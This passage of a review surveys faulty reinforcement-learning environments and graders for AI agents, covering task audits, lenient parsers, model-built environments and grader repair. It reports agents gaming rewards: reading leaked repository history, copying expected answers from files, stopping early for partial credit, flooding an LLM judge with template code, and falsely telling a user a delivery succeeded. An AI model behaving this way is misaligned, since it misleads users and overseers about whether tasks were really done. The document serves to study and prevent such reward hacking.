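R2E-Gym was the cleanest of the three collections. The later audit accepted 59% of its validated tasks, compared with 34% and 40% for the other two, but only half were sound as originally written. The 62.0% also comes from the best of many saved versions of the model, and the average between updates 300 and 500 was 58.4%. There is no run with the same recipe on a repaired version of R2E-Gym, so the result shows that a model trained with a good recipe can learn a lot from faulty tasks, but not how much more it could have learned from sound ones.

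The controlled comparison in *Arctic-SWE* doesn't fill this gap either. Training on the 7,500 audited tasks gave better results than training on a control set of the same size and mix of sources at all five points where the team compared them. But the audit had rejected more than 90% of the control tasks, whereas it would have accepted about 42% of an ordinary sample of validated tasks, so the comparison probably overstates what an audit adds to an ordinary collection. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, the team also didn't match the two sets for difficulty.

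### Rewards for errors that the harness corrected

The most damaging fault that *Arctic-SWE* reports was in the harness. An agent has to write each command in an exact format, and software called a parser turns it into a tool call. Many parsers silently fix small formatting mistakes. This is convenient for users, but in training, a successful attempt reinforces everything the model wrote equally, including the malformed text, so the model has no incentive to keep to the format.

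The team wrote 13 malformed calls and fed them to four public training systems. All four executed most of the applicable calls, and none lowered the reward. When a call gave the same parameter twice, the parsers for this format kept only the last value. In the team's example, the computer ran `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder, instead of `ls`, which lists files.

To see the effect over time, the team repeatedly trained the model on 160 tasks it could already solve at least occasionally. If the training system is sound, the model should eventually learn to solve nearly all of them reliably.

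| Training system | Result on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| A public system that leaves malformed calls unpenalised | Rises to about 70%, collapses by the 11th pass |
| No reward after an invalid call or without a proper submission | Reaches 74.5%, starts to collapse at the 42nd pass |
| The same, with a check of the text before the parser repairs it | Peaks at 87.3%, no collapse |
| The same, with the fixes to generation and updating | Reaches 95.8% |

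The rule in the second row checked calls only after the parser had processed them, so it missed mistakes that the parser had repaired and let through six of the 13 malformed calls. Checking the raw text instead, as in the third row, stopped the collapse. But each row appears to rest on a single run.

*Maco-RL*'s agent had also fallen into the habit of writing malformed calls. The final repairs included ending each attempt at the first malformed call and giving no reward for it.

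Repairing a parser doesn't always produce a better agent. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) compares training with a broken parser, which kept the model's tool calls from being carried out, with training under a repaired one. The repaired parser accepted 16,912 calls, so the model could practise using tools again, but it solved 427 test problems after training, compared with 430 before. This was a single small run, and the test executed the model's code automatically, so learning when to call a tool couldn't raise the score. The fault also differs from one that rewards malformed calls, because it deprives the model of practice rather than teaching it a mistake that it can repeat in every task.

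The use of leaked answers can spread in the same way. *Arctic-SWE* describes a run in which the repositories still contained their later history. The share of attempts in which the agent looked at that history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking there raised the average reward by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exploiting a lenient test in a single repository does not work so widely.

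### A quarter of the terminal tasks

Language models wrote the command-line tasks in the TMax collection, so the tasks' faults don't come from old pull requests. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to read each task's instruction, grader and set-up files without running them. GPT-5.4 judged 35.8% of the tasks to be free of faults. The most common fault it reported, in 40.4% of tasks, was a grader that could accept a wrong solution.

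These verdicts are based on weaker evidence than those in the SWE-Gym audit because nothing was run. Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked 120 tasks without access to the first verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had labelled faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had labelled clean. The true share of clean tasks may therefore be lower than 35.8%.

Some of the faults visibly affected training attempts. One task asked the agent to reconstruct a news ticker from a video. The agent's reconstruction scored 0.368 for similarity, below the required 0.85. It had already found the expected text in a readable file, so it copied that and earned full reward. Another task asked for the strongest frequency in a signal derived from DNA. The agent found the correct one, at position 50,000, but received no reward because the grader contained a fixed answer of 10,000.

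Yao and colleagues kept about 3,500 of the 14,399 tasks, those that looked clean and that GPT-5.4 could solve in at least one of two attempts. Models of 2 to 27 billion parameters trained on these tasks improved, on average, 106% more on one terminal benchmark and 30% more on another than the original TMax models had. These percentages compare gains, so they sound larger than the differences in score. The TMax figures also come from that project's own report, and Yao and colleagues had changed parts of the training set-up, such as where the sandboxes ran.

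A better-controlled comparison used one 8-billion-parameter model and about 3,500 TMax tasks for each training run. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 12.5 before reinforcement learning, 17.7 after training on randomly chosen tasks and 19.4 after training on filtered ones. The 1.7-point advantage isn't all due to better graders, because filtering also removed tasks that were too hard, and the recipe included a penalty for repeating nearly the same command, which improved results by itself. On one of the four benchmarks, the model trained on random tasks scored slightly higher.

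The team's other experiments suggest that, at this scale, adding more kinds of task brings a fairly small further gain. Training on about 800 debugging and system-administration tasks raised the solve rate on unseen tasks of eight kinds from 32.3% to 49.2%. Training on all eight kinds raised it to 53.9%.

The starting model can also determine whether bad tasks do harm. GPT-5.4 judged only 10.1% of the tasks in TermiGen, another generated collection, to be clean. Yao and colleagues trained a model on TermiGen, giving it partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. When the model had first learned from a narrow set of example attempts, its training reward rose but its scores on other benchmarks fell, apparently because it had learned to stop early and collect the partial credit. When it had first learned from a broader set, training on the same tasks with the same reward improved its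 benchmark scores.

### How large the effects are

The table lists the main comparisons, with effects in percentage points. The last effect is an average over four terminal benchmarks, and the others are on SWE-bench Verified unless otherwise noted.

| Change | Effect | Training runs on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Audited instead of original SWE-Gym tasks | +2.4, and +2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro | 3 |
| Stricter tests for 28% of audited SWE-Gym tasks | −0.1, and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro | 3 |
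| Stricter tests for 4,889 tasks with lenient ones | At least +3.6 | 1 |
| No penalty on long attempts | +6.5 | 1 |
| Filtered instead of random TMax tasks, with a repetition penalty | +1.7 | Not reported |

Better tasks raised scores by about 2 to 4 points in the comparisons that found a benefit. That is small compared with the 14.6 points that a good recipe gained from unrepaired tasks, but it can be a large part of what training adds. In SWE-Gym, the audit nearly tripled the average gain, from 1.4 to 3.9 points. In TMax, filtering and the repetition penalty together increased the gain by about a third. These proportions depend heavily on how much the model learned from the faulty tasks.

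The SWE-Gym audit was also cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the language models cost at least $1.30 per task, though this leaves out part of GPT's work. By the earlier break-even calculation, a check at that price pays for itself once a lab spends about $5 on computing for a task, while a check by hand pays for itself at about $370. Even if the audit cost several times $1.30 per task, it would be worthwhile under most of the estimates of what labs spend.

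The models in these experiments had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and none was close to the best of 2026. The effect could be smaller for a stronger model that can guess unstated requirements, as GPT-5.2 did on SWE-bench Verified. It could also be larger, because a stronger model learns nothing more from sound tasks once it solves them every time, so faulty tasks make up a growing share of the tasks that still produce mixed rewards.

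## Environments written and checked by models, 2025–2026

CoinRun's level generator can rearrange platforms and enemies but can't produce a new game, because people wrote its rules. A language model can write the rules too. Low prices make this attractive, but quality is a problem. Language models wrote the TMax tasks, and GPT-5.4 judged only about a third of them free of faults.

### From a theme to a working environment

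Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, describe a system that needs only a theme to start from. It works in six steps:

1. A language model expands the theme into a description of the goals, rules, state and rewards, then rewrites the description as a structured file.
2. A coding agent turns the file into a program. It runs the program, reads the errors and edits the code until the tests pass or its budget runs out.
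3. The coding agent also writes a generator that supplies the starting data for each level.
4. Each level becomes a task, with instructions and a list of actions that the coding agent wrote.
5. The program's reward function is the grader. Another function gives the highest possible reward, which puts scores from different environments on one scale.
6. A simple agent plays briefly to expose crashes, and a validator checks basic properties of each level, such as whether the goal is reachable.

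Starting data is harder to write when it must be consistent across several apps. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) presents a benchmark built around a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. A model wrote the contacts first and then the emails and chats between them, so that the people in the inbox also appear in the address book. Some conflicts remain, such as messages that mention a photo that isn't in the phone's files.

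Another approach is to start with working software. In *SWE-Nexus*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) made 600 programming tasks from 105 repositories. One agent selects existing tests and another records which functions they run. A program then blanks out those functions, and a further agent writes instructions for restoring them. The original code is the known solution, so no model has to write one.

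AutoEnv's environments cost an average of $4.12 each, compared with about $20,000 for a commercial copy of a website. But they are much smaller, with about 470 lines of code and six possible actions on average. Of the environments built from 100 themes, 65 passed the checks, and AutoEnv's benchmark uses 36 of those. If the $4.12 average covers all 100, the total cost comes to $6.34 per environment that passed, or $11.44 per environment in the benchmark.

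The price doesn't include the researchers' time. It is also a poor guide to the environments' training value, because the team used them to compare ways of improving an agent's prompts and code, without training the underlying model. For a lab that does train on such environments, the purchase price may hardly matter. Most of the earlier estimates put the computing cost of a single task above $4, so a faulty environment can waste more money than it cost to make.

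### Websites that look finished

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, a language model generated 500 websites, including shops, banks and clinics, with 6,842 tasks. A program then searched for a sequence of actions to complete each task and found one for only 48.6% of them.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. Each page of the site looked plausible on its own, but the product list gave the price as $24.99 and the product page gave it as $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the stored cart. The site had no working route to the cart, and no button placed the order.

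The researchers also checked 80 of the unrepaired sites by hand and labelled 1,286 defects, or about 16 per site. The automatic count, which used fewer categories of defect, was 12.4 per site.

A program first checks the sites' links and database fields. Four copies of GPT-4 then look for different problems: faulty page structure, implausible content, contradictions between pages, and tasks that an agent can't finish. When one copy finds a defect, others recheck the parts of the site that the defect might affect. The system repairs the most important defects first and is designed to repeat the process until no critical defect remains and every task has a working solution.

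The table compares three methods of finding defects against the researchers' own labels. An unnecessary repair is one made where the researchers found no defect.

| Method | Share of real defects found | Share of reports that were correct | Unnecessary repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 39.4% | 96.1% | 1.2% |
| One GPT-4 checker | 66.7% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Rules and four coordinated checkers | 87.2% | 91.5% | 2.7% |

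After repair, the system's own search found a solution for 94.8% of tasks. The researchers replayed a sample of 240 tasks and got 91.7%, so the automatic estimate was slightly too high.

Checking took an average of 18 minutes per site, but the number of tokens used is unclear. The paper reports 116,400 tokens per site, which would be about 58 million for all 500 sites, yet it also reports a total of about 18 million for generation, checking and repair.

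The team then trained small neural networks on the sites and tested the networks on three outside benchmarks. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and the WebArena tasks are a subset that an agent can complete using only the page's text. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
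| Repaired sites, reward for completion only | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired sites, extra reward for progress | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

The difference between the top and middle rows is the better measure of what repair achieved. It ranges from 2.3 to 9.6 points, and the smallest difference is within the margin of error. The paper emphasises the difference between the top and bottom rows, which also includes the benefit of a more informative reward. When the researchers put individual defects back into repaired sites, missing submit buttons and other faults that made tasks impossible did the most harm to training.

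### Revising environments as the agent learns

A repaired website doesn't change as the agent improves, so its tasks eventually become too easy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOpt*, use language models to write and revise environments between rounds of training. Each round has five steps:

1. A model reads the agent's attempts and records what each task requires and where the agent fails, with links to the evidence.
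2. A planner, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, chooses what the agent should practise and specifies environments for it.
3. A builder, GPT-5.5, writes the environments, tasks and graders.
4. The agent tries some of the tasks. A separate copy of GPT-5.5 reviews the code and the attempts, then accepts the environment or asks for changes, for up to three rounds of review.
5. The agent trains on about 96 tasks and takes a test. The planner compares the results with what it expected and plans the next round.

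Huang and colleagues designed these steps to address three failures they saw when GPT-6 Astra did the job its own way.

GPT-6 Astra's report on 1,860 attempts by the agent covered only 58.8% of the ways the agent failed, according to an evaluation by Gemini. In a later round, the agent wrote invented text into a file that the user had only asked to see. GPT-6 Astra detected a drop in scores for that category of task, but responded by changing the mix of inventory tasks.

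It also built environments that didn't teach the intended skill. A parcel task was supposed to make the agent ask for a pickup time, but the simulated user supplied the time before the agent said anything. A permit task gave a reward of 0.2 for doing nothing. In an audio task, the agent told the user that a delivery had succeeded when the system had rejected it. The agent later completed the delivery and got full reward, because the grader never checked what the agent had told the user.

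Finally, GPT-6 Astra made poor use of the training results. Every recorded attempt at the audio task earned full reward, but it did not make the next batch harder. Only 21.4% of its tasks produced the mixed rewards that GRPO needs, compared with 58.5% under EnvOpt.

The table shows average scores on three tool-use benchmarks after ten rounds. The fixed set consists of 1,000 tasks that GPT-6 Astra wrote once and never revised.

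| Model in training | Before training | GPT-6 Astra's own approach | Fixed set | EnvOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 22.1 | 20.3 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.6 | 21.6 | 32.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 32.2 | 31.0 | 34.7 | 38.5 |

Huang and colleagues also tested each part of EnvOpt separately on the smallest model. The build-and-review process did better than GPT-6 Astra's own approach, but on every benchmark either analyzing attempts or using feedback did better still. Choosing what to teach therefore seems to matter at least as much as building the environments well.

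The planner had seen results from other tasks in the same three benchmarks, which probably helped it prepare the agent for them. The team separately trained one agent for all three benchmarks and tested it on two other benchmarks that hadn't been used for feedback. The gains on those two were smaller, ranging from 0.6 to 5.9 points. The team tested each trained model three times but doesn't report repeating the training.

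### Six checks and what they miss

Teams that build environments use six main checks, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A known solution passes | Broken software and tests that reject the reference | Most other faults in the tests, or an error in the reference itself |
| An empty attempt fails | Rewards for doing nothing | Rewards for doing very little |
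| Different correct solutions pass | Tests that require an unstated name or wording | Strict tests that none of the chosen solutions happens to fail |
| Plausible wrong solutions fail | Lenient tests and shortcuts | Shortcuts that nobody tried |
| The pass rate is in range | Impossible and trivial tasks | Faulty tasks that the agent sometimes passes |
| Someone reads the attempts | Faults that nobody expected | Rare faults, and tricks the agent learns later |

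Yu and colleagues automate the first two checks. They require all the selected tests to pass on the original code, and at least one in each file to fail once the functions are blanked out. Scoring an empty attempt would also have exposed the 0.2 reward in the permit task.

In an unusual version of the pass-rate check, AutoEnv runs a weaker and a stronger model in each environment and discards the environment if the weaker one consistently scores higher, because the reward is then probably close to random. This check would miss a fault that affects both models equally.

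The results of the fourth check depend heavily on which model writes the wrong solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude models for patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, an average of 57.8%. Across the three runs it succeeded on 35 different tasks, so each run missed at least six vulnerable tasks.

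Rajan counted a patch as wrong if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch on any input tried, though some of these patches may be acceptable alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs described in the issue lowers Sonnet 5.5's rate to 21.8%. Sonnet 5.5 had also seen the first 30 lines of the gold patch. When it wasn't shown those lines, its rate was 32.0%, and 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

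Careful human repair doesn't remove every such fault. Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the version of SWE-Bench Pro that engineers had spent 404 hours examining. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests.

A simple program can also produce wrong solutions. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan corrupted the reference output, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted it. Five graders accepted output that was clearly wrong or outside the stated precision. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations were missing. An AI agent told to attack the graders had earned nothing on the four of these tasks that it finished. The agent was looking for shortcuts to a reward, whereas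 Rajan was testing how much error the graders would accept.

### How Gaia2's developers tested their grader

Gaia2 grades an agent by the changes it makes on the simulated phone, such as sending an email or booking a cab. People wrote a reference list of changes for each task. The grader ignores actions that only read information and matches each reference change to one of the agent's remaining actions, requiring exact agreement on details such as which email the agent replied to. A language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, has the right meaning. The grader also checks the order of dependent actions and, where it matters, their timing.

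Froger and colleagues first tested the grader by altering the reference actions. They knew which alterations kept the solution correct and which made it wrong, so they knew what verdict the grader should give. This is a quick way to run the third and fourth checks. However, they point out that it catches only the mistakes they thought of, and that the altered solutions may not resemble what a real agent does.

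They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand and compared the grader with a simpler one that gave a language model all the actions and criteria and asked for a verdict. Both graders used the same Llama model.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Accepted attempts that were correct | Correct attempts that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Gaia2's grader | 98% | 99% | 95% |

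The grader rejects some correct attempts by design. For example, it rejects an attempt if the agent sends a message through the Messages app but the reference sends the same message through the Chats app. The instructions therefore have to leave the agent little room for choice.

Training exposed a fault in an early version of the grader. In search tasks, the only change the agent should make is to send the user a message with the answer. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated template code that had nested conditions and no meaningful answer. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the text, which then accepted the message. The developers added a check on message style, which stopped the exploit and prevented reward hacking in later experiments.

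Froger and colleagues don't say whether they measured the 99% before or after this repair. Either way, a test on 450 existing attempts can't rule out an exploit that an agent learns only in training.

### Repairing graders automatically

Rajan's audit found that 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective, a figure Gupta and Joshi cite. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write tests that would reject known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 rejected it. Rajan looked closely at six defective tests and found ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

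The 61.9% defect rate is for drafts from one older model on 11 tasks. A builder can discard the defective drafts by running each draft on the gold patch, so the rate doesn't mean that most automatically repaired graders are broken.

It is harder to know whether a new test blocks the wrong patch. Rajan first left this to a Claude judge, which only read the tests. Running the tests could check 61 of the judge's approvals, and 30 of those were wrong. In 14 of the 30, the test rejected the gold patch, and in the other 16 it accepted both the gold patch and the wrong one. In the cleanest comparison, the judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

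An earlier version of the audit relied on the judge and reported nine of 11 tasks repaired for $3.60. Gupta and Joshi repeat that figure, but Rajan has since corrected it. The audit's software also had faults. One script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, silently dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway.

Repair worked much better once Rajan ran every new test on both the reference patch and the wrong fix. He identified 324 wrong fixes in a public set of attempts that had been counted as successful and used to train a coding model. For 290 of them, the system produced a test that the reference patch passed and the wrong fix failed. Much of this later work used newer models, which may explain some of the improvement.

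Each of these tests is known to block only one wrong patch and could reject a different correct solution. Rajan didn't train a model with them. The best evidence that automatic repair improves an agent is still a single comparison in *Arctic-SWE*, where rewritten tests added at least 3.6 points.

### Whether a similar model can check the work

Two models with similar training may overlook the same faults. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones. A common formula for the effective number of votes is

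$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as two when $\rho$ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.44, or about 2.3. Asking more models for an opinion therefore soon stops helping.

EnvOpt uses the same model as builder and reviewer, and the reviewer still caught real faults. In one task, the agent had to archive certain files before deleting the originals, but the grader also accepted an extra archive that the task didn't require. The reviewer flagged this, and the builder changed the grader to compare the whole file system with the expected result. However, Huang and colleagues present selected cases and don't count the faults that the reviewer missed.

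A model seems to be a more reliable checker when it has less to decide. Gaia2's grader and the simpler one used the same Llama model, but Gaia2's used it only to judge the meaning of free text and checked everything else with ordinary code. Rajan's judge was often wrong about whether a test would block a patch, and running the test settled the question. When a model writes a test or a wrong solution that a program then runs, its similarity to the model that built the environment matters less.

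Running code can't settle what an instruction means. Rajan found 169 patches in the training data that had passed their tests but behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of them to be wrong fixes, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 88 to be wrong. Both models rejected 56, or 6.4% of the 873 patches tested, and at least one model rejected 10.5%. No person labelled the patches and both reviewers were Claude models, so this range doesn't account for mistakes the two models share.
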